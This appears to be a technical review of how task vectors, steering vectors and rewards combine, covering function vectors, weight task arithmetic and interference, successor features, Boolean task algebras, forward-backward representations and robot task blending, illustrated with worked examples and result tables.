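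Their theory also covers prompts whose examples fit several tasks. The model then retrieves a weighted average of the task vectors, with weights that reflect how likely each task is and sum to 1. This average represents uncertainty about which task to perform, not a request to perform all of them.

### Steering towards an answer that no layer shows

If steering worked by strengthening an answer the model had already partly formed, it should fail where that answer is absent. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, tested this on 12 tasks in six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf steered the models with function vectors, each computed as the average activation for prompts with examples minus the average for prompts without. Nadaf looked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer's activations and ranks the possible next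 tokens. A task counted as readable if the right token was among the top ten for more than 10 per cent of inputs at some layer, and as steerable if the vector gave more than 10 per cent accuracy.

Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both readable and steerable, ten were steerable but not readable, three were readable but not steerable, and one was neither. Nadaf had expected that tasks with only one of the two properties would be readable but not steerable. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for example, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 gave 88 per cent accuracy, but the right token was in the top ten for at most 5.6 per cent of countries.

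The lens readings, which come from runs without the vector, show that a vector can start a computation whose result is not yet visible, but not whether the task itself is readable. A linear probe might easily distinguish a request for a capital from a request for a plural.

Part of the gap probably comes from scoring. Steering counted as successful if the capital appeared anywhere in five generated tokens, while the lens score counted only the answer's first token in the next position. Even with the vector added, the lens reading for capitals in Llama never rose above 7.8 per cent. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so the reading there would be far higher if the model named the capital immediately 88 per cent of the time. The model may have named it one or two tokens later. The first-letter task has a worse problem, since a model that merely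 repeats the word also produces its first letter.

Nadaf then trained small non-linear probes, with shuffled labels as a control, and the probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. Three of the other five cases concern the colours of objects. There are so few colours that even the control probes had the right one in their top ten at least 88 per cent of the time, so the test could hardly have detected anything. In the remaining two cases, a reasonable test did not find the answer.

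Even so, an unreadable answer is no reason to expect steering to fail. In a small Llama model, "behind" was easy to read but almost impossible to steer, so a readable answer doesn't guarantee success either. Decoding the function vector itself is also little help in predicting whether steering will work. When Nadaf applied the model's output step to vectors with over 90 per cent steering accuracy, most of the top tokens were meaningless fragments.

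Parallelism also didn't predict whether a vector would transfer. Nadaf extracted vectors from eight wordings of each task and tried each vector on the other seven. In Llama, a vector for opposites produced the right answer 74 per cent of the time, both on its own wording and on the others. Differences between tasks explained 40 to 58 per cent of the variation in transfer, and the cosine between the vectors for the two wordings added at most 1.1 percentage points.

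### Adding differences between weights

Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues introduced weight task vectors in 2023, in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*. If θ₀ stands for the original weights and θ₁ for the weights after fine-tuning on task 1, the task vector is τ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀. They used these vectors in three ways:

- **Addition:** θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂ should perform both tasks. The numbers α₁ and α₂ set the strengths.
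- **Negation:** θ₀ − ατ₁ should perform task 1 worse and leave other abilities alone.
- **Analogy:** if task A is to B as C is to D, then τ_C + τ_B − τ_A should improve performance on D without any fine-tuning on D.

*Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a stronger form of analogy, in which recombined weight vectors give a network functions it did not have before. Researchers have since applied the same arithmetic to robot policies and to models trained on preference data.

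For addition to work, each vector must change the model's output only on its own task's inputs. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) calls this weight disentanglement. With f(x; θ) for the output on input x, it requires

f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ₀ + α₁τ₁) for every input x of task 1,

the same with τ₂ for task 2, and the original output f(x; θ₀) everywhere else. As *Fine-Tuning Attention Modules Only* (2024) stresses, this is a property of a particular set of task vectors. Two vectors that meet the condition may stop meeting it when someone adds a third.

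### Two tasks with a shared input

Suppose a model's score for giving a long answer is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is 1 for legal questions and x₂ is 1 for questions from customers. Both weights start at zero. One team fine-tunes the model to answer legal questions from staff at length, which gives τ₁ = (1, 0). Another fine-tunes it to answer customers' non-legal questions briefly, which gives τ₂ = (0, −1).

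| Input | τ₁ alone | τ₂ alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal question from staff | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Ordinary question from a customer | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Legal question from a customer | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The merged model does what each team wanted on that team's training inputs. But a legal question from a customer belongs to both tasks, so the condition requires a score of both 1 and −1. The merged model gives 0, which neither team chose.

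The problem remains even if both teams want long answers. τ₂ is then (0, 1), and the shared input scores 2, twice what either team trained for. Halving both strengths lowers that score to 1 but also lowers the score on the other inputs to 0.5.

The effects add exactly in this example, since 1 + (−1) = 0. Interaction is a separate problem that arises because real networks are not linear in their weights. Suppose two successive layers each multiply their input by a weight, so that the output is w₁w₂x. With x = 1 and both weights at 1, the output is 1. Raising either weight alone by 1 increases the output to 2. If these effects added, raising both weights would give 3, but it gives 4.

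The tangent-space argument addresses this second problem. For small changes, the output is approximately

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes with each weight, measured at the original weights. A model that follows this formula exactly is linear in its weights, so the effects of task vectors add on every input. In the example of the two layers, it gives 3. The condition then reduces to τ₂·g(x) = 0 on the inputs of task 1, and τ₁·g(x) = 0 on those of task 2. Linearity cannot guarantee this, and it fails whenever both tasks have to change the output on the same input.

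In practice, task arithmetic also relies on the non-linear part of the model. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that accuracy after addition dropped on every task when researchers applied ordinary CLIP task vectors in the linear approximation. Relative to the accuracy of the single-task models, however, the linear version lost less when tasks were combined, and it was better at negation. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* fine-tunes the linear model directly, which recovers some of the lost single-task accuracy and keeps the vectors just as well separated.

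Newer methods are designed to enforce the condition during training. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) adds a penalty for changing the model's representations on other tasks. The penalty uses a mathematical summary of those tasks, so it doesn't require their data. Such a penalty can prevent accidental overlap, but it can't resolve the conflict when two tasks require different outputs for the same input.

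### Interference in language models

Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, measured how pairs of weight task vectors interact. They predicted the merged model's score for each possible next token by adding the token's scores with each vector alone and subtracting its original score. For example, if the original odds of one token against another are 1:1 and each vector alone makes them 3:1, the prediction for both vectors together is 9:1. They then divided the distance between the predicted and actual probabilities by the distance that the merged model had moved from the original. Because the prediction uses the measured effect of each vector alone, any error comes from combining them.

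They compared two pairs of tasks, code with safety and code with mathematics, after scaling all the vectors to the same length. The table shows how many percentage points higher the measure was for code with safety:

| Prompts | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 6.2 | 6.0 | 9.5 | 4.9 |
| General instructions | 5.3 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 5.3 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | – |

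The same merged model can therefore show a clear difference on code and almost none on mathematics, so the claim that two task vectors "don't interfere" is incomplete unless the inputs are specified. Within the Qwen family, the difference was largest in the largest model, which does not support the hope that interference fades with scale. But these figures compare two pairs of tasks, so they do not show whether the total interaction grows or shrinks with scale, and the models tested go up to only 8 billion parameters.

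Before training vectors for summarisation and translation, Zhu and colleagues predicted which new pairs would interact more than others, and all eight predictions were right. They cite a separate 2026 study by Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, which found that the angle between two weight vectors is a less reliable predictor of interaction.

The format of the prompt mattered as much as its content. On code problems from public benchmarks, the difference between the pairs was 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same problems in the instruction template used for fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.3 points, but it rose to 12.5 in a chat template that fine-tuning had not used. A companion study attributes the fall to the denominator of the measure, not to a weaker interaction. Tests of whether the generated code ran correctly also did not reliably show the difference. A developer who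 checks a merged model only in its training format could miss interference that users would encounter with other prompts.

Adding one task can also improve performance on another. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) compared addition in activations and in weights on the same three skills. They adapted a chess network that imitates players rated 1500 to find forks, pins and skewers separately, using 40 puzzles for each. They represented each skill both as an activation vector, built from the gradient of the correct moves' probability, and as a weight task vector, obtained by fine-tuning.

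| | Numbers stored | Average gain, one skill | Average gain, all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation vectors | 1,152 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Weight task vectors | 663,552 | 0.38 | 0.81 |

The gain is the rise in the log-probability of the right move on new puzzles. With either method, adding the other skills increased each skill's gain by roughly half or more. By the strict condition for weights this is interference, because the vectors for pins and skewers also change the network's moves on fork puzzles. It does no harm because all three reward much the same behavior, playing the tactical move when there is one. The combined change also moved the network further from its original play than any single skill did, so some of the extra gain may come from a stronger push in a shared direction.

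## Rewards add, but the best behaviour does not

Unlike the three chess skills, goals often compete, so that serving one means giving up some of another. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to act to collect reward, defines goals and behaviour precisely enough to prove what adds. The rewards for two goals always add, but adding the best behaviour for each usually doesn't give the best behaviour for both.

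### Rewards, policies and values

A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent takes. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The value Q^π(s, a) is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows policy π from then on. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

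Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, write the reward as a weighted sum of features, r = φ·w. The vector φ records what happens at a step, such as how much food and water an animal finds, and w records how much each is worth to the animal at the time. The expected total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expected totals, so

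Q^π(s, a) = ψ^π(s, a)·w

The successor features, ψ^π, give the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect under policy π. They depend on the policy and the environment but not on the weights, so an agent that has learned them can evaluate the same policy for a new goal with one dot product. For a fixed policy, the value of two goals together is exactly the sum of their separate values.

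### Ten apples or ten pears

Suppose an agent has two actions. Action L leads to a junction where it can take 10 apples or 10 pears, but not both. Action R gives it 6 apples and 6 pears. There is no discounting. The table shows the value of each action if the agent acts as well as possible afterwards.

| Goal | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Apples only | 10 | 6 |
| Pears only | 10 | 6 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 20 | 12 |
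| Apples and pears, one point each | 10 | 12 |

The added values are higher for L, but R is better for an agent that wants both fruits. The total of 20 comes from adding the apples one policy collects to the pears another collects, and no single policy collects both.

The best achievable value is the maximum of ψ^π·w over all policies. Each policy's value is linear in w, but the maximum is not, because a different policy may be best when the weights change. In this example, R is best whenever the smaller weight is more than two thirds of the larger. The sum of the separate best values is never less than the best value for the combined goals, and it is exact only if some way of continuing is best for both goals. Such a continuation exists after R but not after L. Adding values therefore favours actions that keep incompatible options open.

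Subtraction fails for the same reason. For an agent that loses a point for every apple, L is worth 0, because the agent can take the pears, and R is worth −6. Flipping the sign of the apple values gives −10 for L and −6 for R, which favours R, the only route where the agent cannot avoid apples.

One can therefore combine goals at two stages. Adding goal descriptions means adding the rewards, or vectors that encode them, and then working out what to do. Adding behaviour means working out what to do for each goal separately and then adding the resulting values or action preferences. Only adding goal descriptions is safe in general, but it still requires finding the best policy for the combined goal, which is the hard part.

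### Re-scoring known policies

Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues introduced with successor features, avoids some of that work. The agent evaluates every policy it already knows under the new reward, takes the highest score for each action, and chooses the action with the highest result:

π(s) = argmax over a of max over i of Q^πᵢ(s, a)

Suppose the agent has learned one policy for apples and one for pears, and both go left. Each policy's successor features also cover R, the action neither policy chooses, because they predict what would happen if the agent took R first and then followed that policy.

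| Known policy | ψ after L | ψ after R | L re-scored | R re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for apples | (10, 0) | (6, 6) | 10 | 12 |
| Best for pears | (0, 10) | (6, 6) | 10 | 12 |

The agent chooses R, although neither of its known policies ever would. Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every known policy in every state. If the estimated values are off by up to ε, the guarantee weakens by 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 20ε when the discount factor γ is 0.9 and 200ε when it is 0.99.

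The agent does at least as well as the known policies, but it may not be optimal. Suppose R instead leads to a second junction that offers 7 apples, 7 pears or 6 of each. The apple policy would take the apples and the pear policy would take the pears, so R now scores only 7. The agent therefore goes left and gets 10, although the mixed basket was worth 12. To get the 12, it needs a policy that takes the mixed basket. *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) addresses which policies to learn in advance. The features may also be unable to express the new reward exactly, but *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some guarantees still hold in that case.

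### Where exponentiated values add

In some control problems, solutions do combine exactly. Todorov (2009), in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, considers a system that moves at random when left alone. A controller can change the probabilities of the next states, but it pays for how far it moves them from the originals, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. There is also a running cost q(x) for each state and a final cost f(x) where the process ends. Let v(x) be the lowest expected total cost from state x, and define the desirability of x as z(x) = exp(−v(x)). Then

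z(x) = exp(−q(x)) · Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

where p gives the probabilities without control. The equation contains no maximum or minimum, because the KL cost makes it possible to solve for the best control by hand. It is linear in z, so weighted sums of solutions are also solutions. The rule has strict conditions:

- The tasks share the same states, uncontrolled dynamics, running cost and end states, and differ only in their final costs.
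- The cost of control is the KL divergence. Dvijotham and Todorov (2012), in *Linearly Solvable Optimal Control*, add that noise and control must act in the same subspace, so the controller can push only where there is also noise.
- The final cost of the combined task is f = −log(w₁·exp(−f₁) + w₂·exp(−f₂)), and not f₁ + f₂.

The last condition changes which goal the combination serves. Let the final cost for each fruit be 10 minus the number collected, and let both weights be one half:

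| Outcome | Apple cost | Pear cost | Sum of costs | Todorov's combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 apples | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 10 pears | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0.69 |
| 6 of each | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4.00 |

The sum of costs is lowest for the mixed basket, but the combined cost is lowest for a full load of either fruit, so the exact rule solves "apples or pears" rather than "apples and pears". Todorov found the same kind of behaviour in a simulated arm. After he combined the controllers for two distant targets, the arm went to one of them, depending on where it started, and could switch to the other if something knocked it off course.

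Even here, the controllers add in proportions that change with the state. Controller k's share in state x is wₖzₖ(x) divided by the sum of these products over all controllers, so it grows as the system gets closer to achieving that controller's goal. *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) uses the same result to build hierarchies of skills, and *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control* (2025) restates it for a wider family of control problems.

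Language models are often fine-tuned with a similar penalty. *PoEM* (2026) starts with several policies trained from the same reference model with the same KL penalty β, each on its own reward rₖ. It predicts the policy that training on a weighted sum of those rewards would produce. For whole replies, the best policy gives reply y a probability proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(rₖ(y)/β). The logarithm of πₖ/π_ref is therefore rₖ/β plus a constant, so adding these logarithms gives exactly the best policy for the added rewards. The addition works because the whole reply is treated as a single decision, with no later choices.

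The result doesn't carry over to individual tokens. Suppose a reply consists of L or R followed by the fruit, the reference model gives the three possible replies equal probability, and β is 1. The apple policy and the pear policy each start with L about 98 per cent of the time. Adding the logarithms for whole replies gives a policy that chooses R 79 per cent of the time, which is correct for the summed reward. Adding them at the first token gives a policy that chooses L more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

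### Goals as sets

Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020), in *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning*, combine goals with "and", "or" and "not" instead of addition. Their exact results require that:

- all tasks share the same states, actions and dynamics, and every action has a certain outcome;
- rewards differ between tasks only at the goal states, where the episode ends;
- each goal state has one of two rewards, high if the task wants it and low if not.

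Ordinary values are not enough for "and", because they reflect only the best goal for each task. If two tasks share a distant goal but each has a closer one of its own, neither value function contains information about the shared goal. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore learn an extended value Q(s, g, a) for every goal g, with a large penalty for ending up at a different goal. The larger of two tasks' extended values then gives "or", and the smaller gives "and". To get "not", add the values for the task in which every goal is rewarded to those for the task in which none is, then subtract the values for the task being negated.

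In the fruit example, suppose any outcome with apples satisfies one task and any outcome with pears satisfies the other. Only the mixed basket satisfies both, so combining the tasks with "and" leads to R. Averaging the two rewards instead would also give partial credit for 10 apples or 10 pears. But the algebra has only two levels of reward, so it cannot express that 10 apples are better than 6.

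*A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof, 2026) shows that the operations on values are unnecessary. Under these assumptions, a task is defined by its set of desired goals. An agent can combine these sets first, then look up each goal's values from one of two learned functions, one for goals in the combined set and one for goals outside it. For 16 goals, the original method learned six functions. The two-function method performed at least as well after training, which suggests that the algebra was exact because it combined descriptions of goals.

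The rule can fail when actions have random outcomes. Suppose action X leads to room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, Y reaches room 1 with 80 per cent probability and otherwise fails, and Z does the same for room 2. Y is best for room 1 and Z for room 2, but X is best for "either room" because it never fails. This can't be worked out by combining the separate values, since X scores only 50 per cent for each room. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every possible set of goals requires a different action, and 16 goals form 65,535 sets.

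Nangue Tasse and colleagues reported that breaking their assumptions did little harm in practice. The newer experiments support this only for small violations. In a 16-room maze, both methods stayed close to the best possible return when the agent rarely slipped in a random direction. As the probability of slipping rose towards one half, both fell below it, and the original method fell further.

### A vector for every reward

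Forward-backward representations, which Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, introduced, make the two stages explicit. An agent first explores without any reward and learns two networks. The backward network B turns each state into a vector. The forward network F takes a state, an action and a task vector z, and the dot product F(s, a, z)·B(s′) estimates how often the agent will visit s′ if it takes a and then follows the policy for z, relative to how common s′ is in the training data. Given a reward function, the agent computes

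z = average of r(s)·B(s) over the training data

and then chooses the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z. The formula for z is linear in the reward, so the vector for two rewards together is exactly the sum of their vectors. The policy is not linear in z, because F also depends on z and the agent takes a maximum over actions.

In the fruit example, let B be (1, 0) for an apple and (0, 1) for a pear. F for action L is (10, 0) when z gives apples more weight and (0, 10) when it gives pears more weight, while F for R is always (6, 6). For z = (1, 0), L scores 10 and R scores 6. For z = (1, 1), the sum of (1, 0) and (0, 1), L still scores 10 because its F is either (10, 0) or (0, 10), while R scores 12.

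Touati and Ollivier tested such sums in mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game Ms. Pacman. With z = B(g₀) + B(g₁), the agent went to the nearer of two goals. They note that the best values for this task are not a linear combination of the values for each goal. Subtracting a multiple of the vectors for forbidden places made the agent go around those places. They support both results with example paths rather than success rates.

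*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) shows the same on a harder problem, controlling a simulated humanoid. A vector partway between the vectors for two rewards often produced a combination of the two behaviours, such as running with the left hand raised. These goals hardly compete, because a body can run and raise a hand at the same time.

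### How well the vectors work

*Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (2022) compared forward-backward representations with many versions of successor features and found that forward-backward representations performed best overall. But Touati and Ollivier had already warned that preparing for every reward may not give the best performance on a particular one.

This is partly because the method compresses each reward into a short vector. Any part of a reward uncorrelated with B counts as zero, and short vectors blur the rest. In one of Touati and Ollivier's mazes, an agent with 25-dimensional vectors often stopped right next to its goal. Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. With fewer dimensions, the error in the predicted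 values is arbitrarily large for some rewards.

Training is also circular, since F depends on the policy and the policy depends on F. In a problem with only three states, Zheng and colleagues found that the method had not converged after 100,000 training steps. Their "one-step" version learns F for the fixed policy that collected the data, and on the same problem its errors fell below one in ten million. It also beat the original method in 8 of 10 sets of benchmark tasks. But Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *ABI*, got the opposite result on simulated walking and running when they reran the one-step code and took the scores for the original method from an earlier paper:

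| Average return | Original, Zheng | One-step, Zheng | Original, Yao | One-step, Yao |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 400 | 379 | 812 | 129 |
| Cheetah | 271 | 378 | 673 | 364 |
| Quadruped | 246 | 645 | 596 | 314 |

Differences this large between implementations make it hard to say which method is better.

Fixing the policy also has a drawback in principle, because the values that now add exactly are no longer those of the best behaviour. Suppose the policy that collected the data took apples and pears equally often at the junction. L is then worth 5 of each fruit on average and R is worth 6 of each, so the agent goes right even when it wants only apples, and gets 6 instead of the 10 it could get by going left. Yao and colleagues prove a condition under which this kind of evaluation still ranks two actions correctly. Apart from estimation error, the gap between their values must be larger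 than the difference in how much each would gain from better behaviour later. The condition fails here because the gap is 1 and the difference is 5, since L would gain 5 and R nothing.

Such rankings can still be useful in practice. Yao and colleagues used theirs to choose among short sequences of actions proposed by a weak imitation policy. This raised the policy's average return on four sets of movement tasks from 58 to 655, close to the 661 of the best method that trains a policy for every task vector. They tested one reward at a time, so these scores don't show how well the rankings work for sums of rewards.

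The step from reward to vector can also go wrong. Most methods choose z by least squares, which makes the reconstructed reward as accurate as possible on average. If the most rewarding states are rare, the fit mainly reflects the others. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) adjust the least-squares vector to separate high-reward states from low-reward ones, which improved results on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks and 18 of 20 simpler movement tasks. Least squares is linear in the reward, but the adjustment is not, because it first sorts states by whether their reward exceeds a threshold. The adjusted vector for the sum of two rewards need not equal the sum of their adjusted vectors, so exact addition can fail even in the description of the goal.

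Sums of task vectors work as well as they do partly because of how these agents are trained. Touati and Ollivier draw z at random from the whole space during training, and Tirinzoni and colleagues do so for part of theirs. The network is therefore trained to act on blended vectors, so a sum of two goals is not a new kind of input. An agent trained on separate goals has no such training on blends, and a vector extracted from it may encode its preference for L rather than its goal of getting apples.

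## Adding goals inside trained agents

Forward-backward agents can act on a sum of two goal vectors partly because their training includes blended vectors. Some researchers have built addition into training more directly. Others have tried to add and subtract goals in agents whose training did nothing to encourage it, as is the case for most existing models.

### Subtracting the steps already done

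Devin, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Plan Arithmetic*, trained agents to carry out a task after one demonstration in a different layout. A network g takes the first and last states of a stretch of behaviour and returns a vector, which they call a compositional plan vector. The agent chooses each action from what it currently sees and from the difference

g(start of demonstration, end of demonstration) − g(own start, own current state)

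Suppose the task is to take a red cube out of a box and put a yellow one in. The demonstration's vector should stand for both steps. Once the red cube is out, the agent's own vector stands for the finished step, and subtracting it from the demonstration's vector leaves the step of putting the yellow cube in.

Two penalties shape g during training. An additivity penalty pushes the sum of the vectors for a trajectory's two parts toward the vector for the whole. It is zero once the sum is closer to that vector than to another task's by a margin of 1, so the two needn't match exactly. A similarity penalty pulls together the vectors for the same task in different layouts.

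The researchers tested the agents in a crafting game with five skills, such as chopping a tree or making bread. The training demonstrations contained at most four skills, and the agents never saw a sum of two demonstrations. The table gives success rates:

| Agent | One demonstration, 4 skills | One demonstration, 8 skills | One demonstration, 16 skills | Sum, 1 + 1 skills | Sum, 2 + 2 skills | Sum, 4 + 4 skills |
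|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subtraction, both penalties | 61% | 28% | 13% | 60% | 47% | 23% |
| Subtraction, no penalty | 51% | 19% | 9% | 31% | 30% | 5% |
| Subtraction, similarity penalty | 68% | 44% | 31% | 2% | 1% | 0% |
| Subtraction, additivity penalty | 63% | 35% | 27% | 71% | 60% | 26% |
| Subtraction, both penalties | 73% | 40% | 28% | 76% | 64% | 30% |

The agent with only the similarity penalty did best on long tasks but failed almost completely when given sums of task vectors, so good performance on long tasks is not evidence that an agent's task vectors add. For the agent with both penalties, adding the vectors from two two-skill demonstrations worked nearly as well as using the vector from one four-skill demonstration, with success rates of 64 and 73 per cent respectively.

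For a simulated robot arm, the subtraction mattered more than the penalties. With subtraction alone, the arm completed 52 per cent of summed pairs of tasks, and adding both penalties raised this only to 56 per cent. With the additivity penalty but no subtraction, it completed 24 per cent.

Plan vectors can't encode order, because task vectors have the same sum in any order. The agent has to work out from the scene that the red cube must leave the box before the yellow one goes in. If the instruction is to chop the tree and then break the rock, and either order is possible, the plan vector doesn't specify which to do first. Plan vectors also can't encode a task that leaves the world as it was, such as lifting a block and putting it back. If addition is exact, g(x, x) + g(x, x) = g(x, x), so g(x, x), the vector for such a task, is zero.

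*Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* (Bian, Mendez and Hadfield, 2022) kept both penalties but changed the subtraction. The agent takes the vector from its current state to its own goal and subtracts the vector from a point slightly ahead in the demonstration to the demonstration's end, so the difference represents only the next few steps. On unseen sequences of two to eight tasks, average success rose from 39 to 69 per cent.

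Most of this gain comes from giving the new agent a picture of the finished scene in its own layout, which the original agent did not have. With that picture, the older method reached 65 per cent. Removing the two penalties from the new method lowered its score by only about one point, but Bian and colleagues did not test sums of separate tasks, where the additivity penalty had mattered most.

### Cheese and the top-right corner

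In 2023, Alex Turner and colleagues tried similar arithmetic on an agent that hadn't been trained to support it. The agent was a network with 3.5 million parameters that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When Turner's team put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes headed for the cheese and sometimes for the top right.

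To compute a "cheese vector", Turner ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, with the agent at its starting square, and subtracted the activation without cheese from the one with cheese, about halfway through the network. The vector has 32,768 entries. Subtracting it at the starting square gives the activation for the maze without cheese, by definition. Turner also subtracted the same vector at all the other squares, where that result isn't guaranteed, and the agent still largely ignored the cheese.

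The "top-right vector" comes from a different pair of pictures, one of the original maze and one of a copy with an extra corridor to the top-right corner. Adding the difference often drew the agent to that corner, even in other mazes. When both edits were applied together, their effects roughly added. Turner called the ability to mix them "limited but substantial". The cheese vector also worked in the project's other networks, except for one that never went out of its way for cheese.

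The limits were just as clear:

- In small mazes the top-right vector often did nothing, and a vector from a small maze sent the agent to the middle of a larger one.
- In one maze, the vector had a small effect at half strength and a strong one at full strength. Turner found that at 20 times full strength it pushed the agent down and left, away from the corner.
- Subtracting the top-right vector had almost no effect. Nor did adding the cheese vector, except in one maze with another of the networks.
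- Turner tried the cheese vector at every layer and kept the one that gave interesting results.

The evidence for addition consists of pictures of the agent's action probabilities in selected mazes. One commenter on the post proposed a stricter test of whether the change from both edits together equals the sum of the changes from each alone, over a range of strengths. Turner didn't report that measurement.

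Turner's "algebraic value editing conjecture" holds that simple vector arithmetic can deeply change many safety-relevant properties of a model without retraining. For example, one could compute a "niceness vector" from prompts that do and don't lead to nice replies, and add it from then on. If n such vectors combined cleanly, including or omitting each would give 2ⁿ versions of the model, or 1,024 for ten vectors. A teammate objected that, if the conjecture were true, the cheese vector shouldn't be the only one, so Turner looked for the top-right vector as a test. He would have become much more pessimistic if he hadn't found a second vector within a day. His estimate of the chance that this kind of editing would work quickly in language models fell from 60 to 35 per cent and then rose to 65.

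Steering vectors have since changed many traits of language models, which supports the modest part of the conjecture. The claim that they combine cleanly has less support, because vectors for different traits often interfere with each other.

### A goal or a perceived path

One commenter suggested that the top-right vector makes the agent see a path to the corner, rather than making it want to go there. The vector is the difference between a maze with a corridor and a maze without one. If the agent already values going up and to the right, an illusory corridor would be enough to send it to the corner without changing its values. This would also explain why subtracting the vector does nothing, since the mazes had no corridor to remove.

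Another commenter doubted this explanation because the presence of a path presumably feeds into some measure, later in the network, of how attractive the corner is, and lowering that measure should have an effect whether or not there is a path. A third pointed out that ordinary non-linear units can cause such asymmetries, since a ReLU unit that already outputs zero doesn't respond to further subtraction. The asymmetry is therefore inconclusive.

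A maze with a real corridor to the corner would better test whether the vector encodes a perceived path or attraction to the corner. If it encodes a perceived path, adding it there should change little, and subtracting it should make the agent act as if the corridor were blocked. If it encodes attraction, adding it should still make the corner more attractive. Both explanations fit Turner's loose definition of "wants X" as an influence that steers the agent towards X in certain contexts, but they have different implications for other agents. A perceived corridor attracts this agent because cheese used to be in that corner, and an agent with a different history could perceive the same corridor and ignore it.

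A simpler experiment shows how a vector can distinguish two goals without influencing the choice between them. Poupart and colleagues trained a small network to cross a grid by either of two routes, then tried to make it prefer the upper one. The usual method subtracts the average activation on the lower route from the average on the upper. This network's activations depend only on what it currently observes, so they are the same at the fork whichever route it is about to take. The fork therefore cancels out of the difference, and the vector reflects only the squares after the choice. Adding it changed the probability of the upper route from 43 to 41 per cent. They then built a vector from the gradient of the chosen action's probability, so that it reflected the choice itself, and adding this vector raised the probability to 82 per cent.

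Even vectors built from gradients don't always promote the intended goal. In simulated football, a passing vector raised one team's completed passes from 6 to 30 per match on average. But when Poupart and colleagues fitted a passing vector to another team's own matches, that team's completed passes fell from 70 to 28.

### Switching between two robot tasks

Robot models are a harder test because each goal requires a long series of movements. Li (2025), in *VLAs are Confined yet Capable of Generalizing to Novel Instructions*, studied π0, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a robot arm. In LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks, π0 could put the cream cheese in the bowl and put the bowl on the cabinet, but it usually failed at new combinations such as putting the cream cheese on the cabinet.

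Li made a vector for each familiar task by averaging the activations at the instruction's tokens, in almost every layer, over 20 demonstrations. With the instruction blanked out, π0 succeeded on 16 to 28 per cent of attempts, depending on the set of tasks. Adding the right task's vector raised the success rate to between 81 and 94 per cent.

To combine two tasks with vectors T₁ and T₂, Li changes the activation h at each step:

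h → h + [(1 − α)T₁ + αT₂] − [(1 − α)T₂ + αT₁]

The number α rises steadily from 0 to 1, usually over about as many steps as an ordinary task takes. The formula simplifies to h + (1 − 2α)(T₁ − T₂). At the start, the edit adds the full vector for the first task and subtracts the full vector for the second. Both fall to half strength a quarter of the way through and to zero halfway through, and then the signs reverse. The edit pushes towards one task and away from the other and never adds T₁ + T₂, so it is not additive composition of two goals. The schedule for α sets the order of the tasks, which a sum cannot encode.

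Li tested the method on 20 recombined tasks, with ten attempts at each:

| Method | Success |
|---|---|
| π0 with the new task's instruction | 9% |
| Blended vectors, blank instruction | 25% |
| First task's instruction, then the second's from halfway | 69% |
| Blended vectors, new task's instruction | 83% |

Changing the written instruction halfway through a task, without adding vectors, produced 60 of the 74 points gained. π0 could already do both halves of most tasks, but mainly had trouble moving from one to the other. Adding the vectors gave another 14 points, but only when the instruction was also changed.

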